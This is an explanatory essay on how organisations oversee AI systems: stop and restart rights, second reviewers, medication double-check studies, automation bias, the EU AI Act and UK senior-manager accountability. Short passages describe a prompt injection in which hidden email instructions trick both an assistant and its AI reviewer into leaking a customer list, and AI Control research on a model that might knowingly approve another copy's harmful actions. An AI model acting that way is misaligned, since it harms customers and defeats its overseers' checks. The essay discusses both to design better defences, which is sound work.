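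Knight's staff also had no usable right to stop the router. The firm had no procedure for halting it when it malfunctioned, and the technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Somebody could presumably have disconnected it, but the staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. The firm knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they reached their limits on profit and loss.

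During the search, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, and it began sending bad orders from them as well. The staff were changing a live system, and nobody had checked what the earlier version would do, though they may have thought they were retreating to a safer one. They were again using the right to act, with no second person to question the decision. Returning an AI system to its previous version carries the same risk if the data or permissions around it have changed.

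In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

The firm did have a named person accountable for its controls. SEC rules required the chief executive to certify each year that those controls complied with the market access rule. In March 2012 he certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and he didn't notice the error. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates, in a report that contained a similar mistake. The reviews behind these certificates had not covered the possibility of a router malfunction. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could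 send erroneous orders.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule. It believed that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. This is probably true, if the second technician had looked at all eight servers. A prompt stop would have been more broadly useful, because it would have limited the loss even from a fault that no reviewer could have spotted.

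### The cost of a needless stop

People hesitate to stop a system partly because they might be wrong. At Knight, disconnecting the router would have interrupted customers' orders, and an employee who did so over a harmless glitch might have been blamed. But the faulty trading lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute. Suppose that a halt would have cost $1 million and that investigating first would have taken five minutes, in which a real fault would have lost about $50 million. Halting first would have been cheaper on average if the chance of a real fault was more than about 2 per cent.

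An organisation may, however, want fewer people to hold the right to stop a system that does little harm by running and would be disruptive to stop. Giving more people the right makes a missed stop less likely but a needless one more likely. Everyone else can still raise an alarm that someone with the right must answer. A stop can also be limited. If the hospital's scan-reading tool begins to flag a few healthy patients, suspending it everywhere could delay the diagnosis of others, so the clinical lead may do better to suspend it only for the affected group.

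The organisation also has to protect people who stop a system in good faith. The offshore rules forbid reprisals, but they grant the authority to stop when an imminent danger "exists". A worker who stopped a job over a danger that turned out not to exist might wonder whether the rules protected them. An organisation should say explicitly that it protects anyone who honestly believed there was a danger, even if they were wrong.

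A written promise will not help much if the employee's manager loses a bonus whenever the system is down. The organisation could leave good-faith stops out of the team's performance targets and send any complaint about a stop to someone outside the team. It should also keep the first report short, perhaps just the time and what the person saw, so that paperwork does not discourage anyone from stopping the system.

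If one person keeps stopping the system needlessly, the cause may be a bad alarm or poor training, and both can be fixed. Someone who stops the system to settle a quarrel with another team should lose the right to stop it, but that team's manager should not make the decision.

### When stopping is dangerous

A shutdown does not always make a system safe. The core at Three Mile Island melted after the reactor had shut down, because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat and still needs cooling. The offshore rules partly address this by making the person in charge of the work responsible for making sure it stops in an orderly and safe way. At Knight, disconnecting the router would have prevented further bad orders, but the firm would still have had to get rid of the shares.

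The usual solution is to prepare a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain while people work out what went wrong. For a reactor, this means stable temperature, pressure and coolant flow as well as lower power. Operators who do not have time to understand a problem can then reach the safe state by following a procedure written in advance.

AI systems also need a safe state if people or other software depend on them. If someone cuts off an AI agent while it is moving customer records between databases, the records could be left split between the two. Its safe state might be to finish moving the current record and then stop. An email assistant could lose its permission to send messages but keep its drafts for a person to review. A hospital can safely suspend its scan-reading tool only if it has enough radiologists to read the scans without it.

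The engineers should build the safe state and rehearse the switch to it before the launch, and the person who approves the launch should refuse if they have not. The engineers may want to offer both an orderly stop and an immediate one. The person with the right to stop the system should be free to use either, because an agent that is leaking confidential records should not be allowed to finish the record it is working on.

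When there is no safe state, or reaching it takes judgement, the arrangement between captain and dispatcher is a better model than giving everyone a stop button. The organisation gives the decision to the person who knows the situation best, and assigns someone else to watch, raise problems and record the answers. The watcher also needs authority to act if the decision-maker cannot be reached.

### Who may restart

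In February 1983, workers at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey restarted a reactor without realising that its automatic shutdown had failed. *Fission Stories #106*, a blog post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes the incident. On 22 February the automatic system signalled a shutdown, but the breakers that should have carried it out did not open until operators shut the reactor down by hand. Control-room indications and computer data showed the failure, but the workers missed it and restarted the plant. The breakers failed again on 25 February. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the plant's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to that time.

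The operators had correctly used their right to stop. The mistake was treating the successful shutdown as the end of the matter. The NRC's *Generic Letter 83-28* (1983) told nuclear operators to fully understand the cause of an unscheduled shutdown, and how the safety equipment had responded, before restarting. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, plants also had to be able to record and recall the data needed for the diagnosis. The NRC later reviewed Salem's new restart procedure, including how the plant would decide whether a shutdown needed an independent review.

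Restarting a system should need more consent than stopping it, because a stopped system is in a safe state and there is usually time to ask someone else. People also now have a reason to distrust the system. Those who lose money while it is off will want it back on, which makes them poor judges of whether the problem is solved.

Offshore, anyone can stop the work, and one designated person can restart it without a second signature. The rules restrict who that person is and what she must determine, rather than requiring more people to agree. This is quick, but it depends heavily on her judgement, and the written record may come only after the work has resumed. The nuclear approach requires more evidence and takes longer.

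The person with the right to act should restart an AI system only after seeing a written explanation of why it was stopped and evidence that the cause is gone. A second person should agree to the restart, and neither should be the manager whose target depends on the system. If engineers changed the model or its permissions during the repair, the organisation should treat the restart as a new launch and run the same tests.

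Whoever stopped the system should see the explanation and have a chance to object, since they may know something the engineers have missed. But they should not be able to veto the restart. Otherwise anyone with the right to stop the system could keep it off permanently, and the organisation would soon give that right to fewer people. The organisation should also have someone on call to approve restarts, because employees will hesitate to stop the system if they expect a needless stop to keep it down for a week.

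## Judging whether a second check adds protection

A second person's approval is worth waiting for only if she catches bad actions that the first person missed. How often she does depends on how careful both people remain and how often the same thing fools them both.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of the bad actions she sees. If a second reviewer also misses 10%, and his misses are independent of hers, 10% of 10%, or 1%, will get past both. People who add a second signature to a form tend to expect a tenfold improvement like this.

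In practice, the misses often have a common cause. Both reviewers may rely on the same misleading summary, or the same trainer may have taught them both to ignore a warning sign. Call the share of bad actions that each reviewer misses *m*, and the share of those misses with a common cause *b*. Common causes then get *bm* of the bad actions past both reviewers. Each reviewer also misses (1 − *b*)*m* for reasons of their own, and only coincidence makes both do so at once. Together they miss approximately:

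*bm* + ((1 − *b*)*m*)²

If *m* is 10% and *b* is 30%, common causes contribute 3% and coincidence adds about 0.5%, so the pair misses about 3.5%. The second reviewer is still useful, but a third with the same blind spots would lower the figure only to about 3%.

Each reviewer may also be less careful because they know the other is checking. If each now misses 20%, the pair misses 8%, which is hardly better than one careful reviewer. If half of their misses also have a common cause, the pair misses 11%.

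| Reviewers | Each one misses | Misses with a common cause | Bad actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, careful | 10% | – | 10% |
| Two, careful and independent | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Two, careful | 10% | 30% | 3.5% |
| Two, relaxed | 20% | 30% | 8% |
| Two, relaxed | 20% | 50% | 11% |

For two people who each miss 20%, the break-even value of *b* is about 44%. Above that, the organisation would do better to use only one of them and tell that person that nobody else is checking.

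### The same sums for a stop

Suppose two people each independently notice 90% of the occasions when a system needs stopping. If both must agree to stop it, they will do so on 81% of those occasions (90% of 90%), so the share of missed stops rises from 10% with one person to 19% with two. If either can stop the system alone, the share falls to 1%.

The figures above assume independent misses. With a *b* of 30%, missed stops come to about 16.5% if both must agree and 3.5% if either may act. The choice of rule still matters a lot, but less than it would if misses were independent.

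Letting either person stop the system causes more false alarms. If each would wrongly stop it on 10% of harmless occasions, and their errors are independent, it will be stopped on 19% of those occasions, compared with 1% if both must agree. Requiring a second approver has the same drawback. If each approver wrongly refuses 10% of good actions, again independently, together they will block 19%.

### Sagan's three warnings

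After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why extra guards could make them less secure.

One way a second check can fail to add protection is common-cause failure, which Sagan calls common-mode error. An added component can introduce a fault that brings down the whole system. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains this with aircraft engines. Adding engines makes it less likely that all of them fail, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the aircraft. Similarly, each added guard is a potential insider whom terrorists might recruit. A second approver for an AI system is another person whose password an attacker could steal. The stolen password is a small risk if the approver's account can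 only approve requests, but a large one if the account can also change the system.

Another of Sagan's problems is social shirking, in which people make less effort because they believe others will do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, applies this to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the reason nobody caught the mistake. This is only a guess, and the reviews might not have revealed an upside-down switch however hard everyone tried.

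The last problem is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because the system seems safer. The formula for two reviewers leaves this out, because overcompensation increases the number of bad actions rather than the share that reviewers miss. Suppose a second reviewer cuts the share of bad actions that get through from 10% to 3.5%. If the product team responds by submitting three times as many bad actions, slightly more will get through than before.

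According to Ghaffarzadegan, Yellman thought that Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy, and Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a guard force supported two of Sagan's three warnings. Common-cause failure made security fall as the force grew, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the facility more exposed to common-cause failure. Because he built the simulation from Sagan's hypotheses and had little real data, it shows that the mechanisms are coherent but gives little evidence of how common they are.

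Norman adds a fourth problem, which is that the most dedicated workers will defeat a safety measure that stops them from doing their work. They prop locked doors open with waste baskets. In an office with two approvers, one might leave her password with the other before going on holiday.

### How nurses check medicines

The best evidence on second checks probably comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. In an independent check, each nurse works out separately what the patient should receive. In a "primed" check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, so both can easily make the same mistake.

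For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) had trained observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. The hospital's policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and described in detail how to do one, but only 36 of those doses (1%) received one. Another 92.5% received a primed check, and the rest received an incomplete check or none.

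The required checks made no detectable difference. The observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. These rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Most of the errors had little potential for harm. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison group had only 231 doses, so a modest benefit remains possible. The study also could not show whether independent checks work, because the nurses hardly ever did them.

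Results were better when nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check. They asked for one on 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses (confidence interval 5% to 46% lower). Nurses with under two years' experience asked more often, which suggests that people seek a check when they feel unsure. However, the comparison was not randomised, and nurses who ask for a check may also be more careful in other ways.

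Earlier research had not settled whether a second check reduces errors. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) found 13 relevant studies and rated three as good quality. Only two of those measured the effect on errors. One observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. The other was a simulation by Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) with 43 pairs of nurses. A third of the nurses in the double-check group caught a wrong dose, against 9% in the single-check group, but with so few pairs the difference could have been due to chance. The simulation also used insulin for one group and a sedative for the other, and nurses may be warier of insulin.

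Koyama and colleagues also describe a much larger trial from 1992, covering 129,234 doses on three wards for elderly patients. The error rate was 2.1 per 1,000 doses with double checks and 3.0 with single checks. Both rates are far lower than those in Sydney, probably because the trial relied on charts and voluntary reports, which miss many errors. None of the 13 studies measured whether double checks reduced harm to patients.

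### Does independence fix the problem?

The Sydney nurses may simply have failed to follow a good policy. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised simulation of independent double-checking with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked both alone and in pairs that checked independently, with 640 opportunities to catch errors planted in the medicines. Single nurses caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%.

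This is an improvement, but a much smaller one than independent checks should produce. A single nurse missed 33.7%, so two nurses with unrelated misses should have missed about 11%, but they missed 22.3%. If each nurse was as careful in a pair as alone, the formula implies that roughly 60% of their misses had a common cause.

They were probably not as careful. The researchers found evidence of social loafing (their name for Sagan's shirking), particularly among nurses with less than five years' experience. These nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair. Working in pairs gave them no significant benefit, since they caught 67% of errors in pairs and 73% alone. More experienced nurses caught 82.5% in pairs and 63% alone. Pairs also needed about five extra minutes for each set of medicines.

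Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks. She writes that nurses in the simulation were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. This seems to describe each nurse's own performance, since the pairs caught more errors overall. A second check can make each person worse at catching errors while making the pair better, and which effect is larger depends on the people.

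The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, recommends double checks, but only for selected high-risk tasks. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* cites studies in which checks caught up to 95% of errors, though checks in other studies in the same table caught far fewer. Westbrook and colleagues dispute ISMP's claim that the evidence is good enough to justify the effort, but ISMP agrees that hospitals use too many double checks.

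ISMP also explains which errors a second person will catch. A colleague who repeats a nurse's calculation is unlikely to make the same arithmetic slip, but if two drugs come in nearly identical bottles, both nurses may well confuse them. Independent checking works well against one person's mental slips, but a confusing label can mislead both people, so changing the label is the better remedy.

Sometimes the second person checks the step that contains the error and still approves it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers watched teams treat simulated child patients in an emergency. All 29 errors that had not yet reached the patient at the time of the double check went on to do so. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. Rank may also make a second check less effective. For *Double checking medicines*, Armitage (2008) interviewed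 40 health professionals at a hospital in northern England, and the main themes included deference to authority and a reduced sense of responsibility. A junior engineer who reviews her director's request to widen an AI system's permissions may face the same difficulty.

### People who review AI output

ISMP gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and asks a colleague, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" A person who approves an AI system's recommendation is in much the same position as the colleague, because she sees the proposed conclusion before she has formed her own. She may also have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs.

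In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans to rate, along with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better but still fell from 82% to 46%.

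Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73%, against 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial was small and used invented cases, but it tested the kind of trained reviewer that many organisations plan to rely on.

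People may relax without noticing, and their behaviour may not show it. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected. Towards the end of the task, those working with the robot found 3.3 defects on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups had spent about the same amount of time on the boards and searched about the same share of them. A manager who measures how long reviewers look at each AI decision could therefore wrongly conclude that they are paying attention.

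Asking the reviewer to decide before she sees the AI's answer may help. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach with 199 people, along with designs that made them wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. People using these designs relied less on wrong advice than people who saw the advice with an ordinary explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least, so an organisation that adopts one should expect complaints.

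For an approval, the reviewer could read the customer's complaint and say what refund she would give before seeing the AI's proposal. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it is probably practical only for a sample of actions or for the most serious ones.

### A second AI model as the reviewer

Because people are slow and tend to accept what a machine proposes, an organisation may want another AI model to do the second check. A model can review every action at little cost and does not get bored. It doesn't count as the second person in four-eyes control, but it could reduce the number of bad actions if its errors differ from those of the model it reviews.

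Different models tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers, so using a reviewer model from another company is not enough to make the check independent.

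The 60% figure measures how often the models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It can't be used as *b* in the formula, which is how often the reviewer fails when the first model has failed. It does suggest that the models often go wrong for the same reason, which would make *b* high.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models grading other models' answers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Mistakes also became more similar as models became more capable. If this trend has continued, the errors of today's much stronger models overlap even more. An organisation should measure this overlap for the pair of models it plans to use.

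Two models can also fail together because they read the same thing. Suppose an email contains hidden instructions to forward the company's customer list. If the assistant and the AI reviewer both read the email, the instructions may trick both of them. The reviewer could instead see only the proposed action and the rules about customer data. It would have less context, but the attacker could not address it directly.

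If a model might be trying to get harmful actions approved, a further danger is that another copy of it could knowingly let them through. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) studied ways to use a powerful model that might be doing this. In one, a weaker, trusted model picked out the stronger model's most suspicious work for people to check. The weaker model is a worse judge of code, but it has less in common with the model it is watching.

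Ordinary software may be a better second reviewer than either a person or a model if the organisation can write down what it wants to check. ISMP recommends barcode scanning over a second nurse for confirming that the drug and patient are correct. Similarly, a program that rejects any refund above $200 checks only the amount, so it will not make a mistake by misreading a customer's email. It cannot decide whether the customer deserves the refund, which still takes judgement.

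If an AI reviewer and a person both check an action, the person should record her decision before she sees the AI's verdict. Otherwise automation bias can lead her to defer to the AI, and her check then adds no protection.

### When a second check is worth its cost

Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. One careful reviewer lets 10 of the bad actions through. Adding a second reviewer, with a *b* of 30%, reduces this to about 3.5, preventing another 6.5. If each review costs $5, the second reviewer costs about $50,000, or $7,700 for each bad action prevented. This might be worthwhile for transfers of $100,000, but not for refunds of $40. If having a second reviewer makes both less careful, so that each misses 20% of bad actions, about 8 get through. That is only 2 fewer than with one careful reviewer, so the cost rises to about $25,000 for each one prevented.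 The organisation should also add the cost of good actions that the second reviewer wrongly refuses.

An organisation can estimate these figures by planting bad actions, as the researchers did with the nurses, and making sure that none can take effect. Suppose it plants 200 and each reviewer misses 20. If their misses are unrelated, both should miss about two of the same actions. If both miss the same eight, the second reviewer is missing 40% of the actions that the first one missed, and the pair lets 4% of the planted actions through. With a sample of only 20 misses, the true value of that 40% could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%, so the organisation should repeat the test before relying on it. The test should also compare how each reviewer performs alone with how they perform when they know about each other, because counting shared misses will not show how much they have relaxed.

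The second reviewer needs a specific question to answer. In one simulation that ISMP cites, nurses using a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, but 80% when it prompted them to verify the patient's identity. For an AI system, a reviewer asked "Is this recipient on the customer's account?" is likely to catch more errors than one asked "Is this email acceptable?" The second reviewer should answer without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion, and should have enough standing to refuse.

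It also helps to find out what other people already check. ISMP describes how a hospital might find that a prescriber, a computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all confirm a cancer patient's body surface area, which determines the dose, while nobody confirms that the treatment is due that day. The hospital could improve safety without hiring anyone by having one of them check the due date instead. Similarly, product, legal and engineering teams could easily all read the same test summary for an AI system while none of them checks its permissions.

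Reviewers may also check more carefully when they have fewer checks to do, since someone who has done 200 that day will struggle to think about the next. An organisation could keep second checks compulsory for actions that could do serious damage and are hard to reverse, and let reviewers ask for one whenever they are unsure. The Sydney study gives some support for optional checks, though it mostly involved lower-risk doses.

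An organisation should be willing to remove a second check that does not work. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Children's Hospital Association, 2021) describes an American children's hospital that ran at least four projects in five years to make nurses follow the double-check procedure, with no appreciable change in medication errors. Westbrook cites a study by Konwinski and colleagues (2024) of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase.

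That is encouraging, but a study of this size could miss a rare disaster, and preventing rare disasters is often the reason for having two people. An organisation can remove a check on small refunds, watch the losses, and restore the check if they rise, but it has much less room to experiment when an action could destroy its customer records.

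## Finding which people the law expects to be named

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to assign people to oversee high-risk systems, but does not specify who in the organisation is accountable for how well they do it. British financial rules make senior managers personally accountable for each part of a firm, but let the firm decide who oversees its AI. US federal agencies must each have a chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI.

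### What AI providers must build

The AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the hospital example, the vendor of the scan-reading tool is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A company that builds hiring software for its own use can be both.

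The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The duties would not normally cover an assistant that drafts office emails.

Article 14 of the Act concerns design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider can build these measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

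- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These abilities closely match the duty to monitor and the right to stop. The article has much less to do with the right to act, and it does not specify who approves a launch or who may restart the system after a stop.

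The requirement on automation bias may do less to prevent it than it appears to. A provider might try to meet the requirement with an on-screen warning and a training course, but training did not protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from automation bias.

### Whom deployers must assign

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Natural persons" means human beings, so a form that names the "compliance department" as the overseer probably doesn't meet the requirement.

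This list covers most of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective overseer. The Act does not define support, but it could reasonably include enough time and staff, which would help with self-control. The list does not cover fitting intentions, so the hiring manager with posts to fill could satisfy the article and still be a poor choice to oversee the software's fairness.

Other parts of Article 26 place duties on the deployer as an organisation, and the Act leaves it free to decide which staff carry them out. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. If nobody makes a required report, the deployer has broken the law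 even if it never decided who should make it.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people from a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. For example, if a football stadium lawfully uses such a system to find banned fans and it flags a man at the gate, the stadium cannot act on the match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

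The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport. Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are also exempt, but only where EU or national law treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate, so a police force cannot exempt itself. This exception could remove the second check in cases where a false match leads to an arrest.

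A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) allows the two people to come from different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Under the same recital, automatic logs may be a sufficient record of their checks. The Act requires separate checks but does not expressly forbid the second person from knowing what the first decided. Two guards who look at the same blurred photograph beside the same high match score may well make the same mistake, so the stadium would do better to hide the score and the first guard's answer from the second.

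### What the AI Act leaves open

The Act does not require a deployer to make any particular executive accountable for oversight. It has no equivalent of the data protection officer whom EU privacy law requires some organisations to appoint. A bank could assign 20 competent overseers to its credit-scoring system without making anyone accountable if the night shift is left unstaffed.

Providers have a somewhat stricter duty, because Article 17 requires them to have a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. Some deployers, including public bodies, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment describing how they will implement human oversight and what internal governance they will use if the risks materialise. A deployer could name an accountable owner in the assessment, but the Act doesn't require it to.

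The main penalties also fall on organisations. A deployer that breaches its duties under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. The Act sets no fine for a manager who leaves overseers without support, though her employer or another law might penalise her.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU originally planned to start them in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but postponed them that year through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices. A five-year contract signed now for such a system should oblige the vendor to supply a usable way to stop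 the system.

### How British finance names senior managers

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. This was Thompson's problem of many hands, and the government responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. According to *PS12/26* (2026) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the regime began in 2016 and aims to make the most senior decision-makers accountable for their actions. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. It shares responsibility for the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

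The firm first allocates responsibility for its main activities to senior managers and applies to the regulator for their approval. The PRA (2026) distinguishes the executives who run areas such as risk management or a key line of business from those whose role is oversight. Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities*, a formal document that sets out what they are accountable for. Many firms must also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, which makes it easier to notice when two executives each think the other is responsible for something.

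A legal *duty of responsibility* applies when the firm breaks a rule. To penalise a senior manager under this duty, the regulator must show that the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred and did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. The government had planned to make managers prove their innocence, but Parliament dropped this in 2016.

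A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. They may delegate the work, but they must choose an appropriate person and oversee how that person does it. A head of lending can have an analyst monitor a credit model, but she remains accountable for it.

The *reasonable steps* standard answers part of Matthias's objection. A manager is liable only if the regulator finds something the manager could and should have done, so a system's unpredictable behavior is not enough by itself.

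### The TSB case

Reasonable steps are easiest to understand through a case in which a manager did not take them. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, used the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together called SABIS, would build and run the platform with the help of outside suppliers. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) records that TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had previously been chief executive of one of these subsidiaries.

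TSB's records would have made it easy for the PRA to work out whom to question. Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered the bank's information technology and the design and management of the migration. He shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager, but the bank had specified that he was responsible for its relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability.

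TSB planned to migrate in November 2017, but Abarca was instrumental in its decision to postpone. The new plan emphasised testing heavily, but the programme soon fell behind, and TSB departed from important parts of the plan to keep to its schedule. The bank had moved a few services early, and each move ran into problems. Abarca did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could deliver the rest.

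On 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the migration, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. The letter also referred to confirmations from outside suppliers, but SABIS was still waiting for some of these, and the suppliers had attached caveats. The confirmations were partly statements of what the companies intended or expected, and Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically. In a memo recommending that the migration go ahead, he wrote one paragraph saying that SABIS was ready and its letter was reliable. He did not attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it.

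TSB's board could have believed that the suppliers, SABIS and TSB's chief information officer had each confirmed that the platform was ready. But each confirmation relied heavily on the one before it, so less had been checked than the number of confirmations suggested.

The migration took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the disruption affected all 550 branches. Some of the problems lasted for months. The direct causes were mostly the configuration, capacity and coding of the new systems, but the PRA concluded that Abarca's failings had contributed to the disruption.

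The PRA fined him £116,600 for breaking the conduct rule and cut the fine to £81,620 because he settled early. The PRA and the FCA had already imposed a joint penalty of £48.65 million on the bank.

Abarca's offence was accepting SABIS's assurances too readily, not failing to spot a coding error. The PRA did not accept that contracts meeting its outsourcing rules were enough. Reasonable steps would have included challenging the letter, finding out which of its claims were already true, and reassessing SABIS after the early problems. It made no difference that SABIS belonged to the same corporate group.

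A vendor may send the owner of an AI system a similar letter, promising that a new model has passed its safety tests. The owner should ask which tests the vendor has finished, whether they resemble her organisation's use of the model, and what went wrong in the pilot. If her board has to approve the launch, it should see the vendor's caveats as well as her summary.

### Why there is no senior manager for AI

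The regime has no dedicated senior manager role for AI. In an October 2022 discussion paper, one of a series on AI that Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution* describes, the regulators asked whether firms should have to give a senior manager specific responsibility for AI. A year later, they reported that most respondents did not think this would help.

The main argument for this is that AI falls under several executives' existing responsibilities. Under the current arrangement, a chief operating officer typically answers for technology, a chief risk officer for risk controls, and the head of each business for its activities. A bank may use AI to approve loans, detect fraud and answer complaints. A single head of AI would not control the lending policy or the staffing of the complaints team, so she would have to answer for results that other executives had largely determined. Those executives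 might also pay less attention to their own systems.

The disadvantage is that each of these people can plausibly think a faulty loan model is somebody else's responsibility. To prevent this, a firm can amend their statements of responsibilities to mention AI systems explicitly, without waiting for a regulator to create a new title.

The FCA has kept to this position. *AI Regulation in Financial Services*, by the law firm BCLP, reports that the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee its approach remained technology-neutral and relied on existing rules.

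### The Mills Review: accountability as AI becomes more autonomous

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, ranked uses of AI by how much is left to the person:

| Level | The person's role | How well the senior managers regime works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who uses AI as a tool | Effectively |
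| 2 | Collaborator, who plans and acts with the AI | Effectively |
| 3 | Consultant, who guides the AI and decides on its recommendations | Effectively, but may need real challenge of the AI's output |
| 4 | Approver, who authorises what the AI has prepared | With more difficulty, because oversight is harder |
| 5 | Observer, who monitors an AI acting within set limits | Under pressure, because meaningful human control is hard to demonstrate |

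At level 5, a senior manager remains accountable but may find it harder to exercise control or to prove that she did. For example, if an AI agent moves customers' savings between accounts all day, the manager never sees most of the transfers. The model may also behave differently after an update, which another company may control. Mills warns that the regulator may be unable to identify somebody who was responsible in practice for what the AI did.

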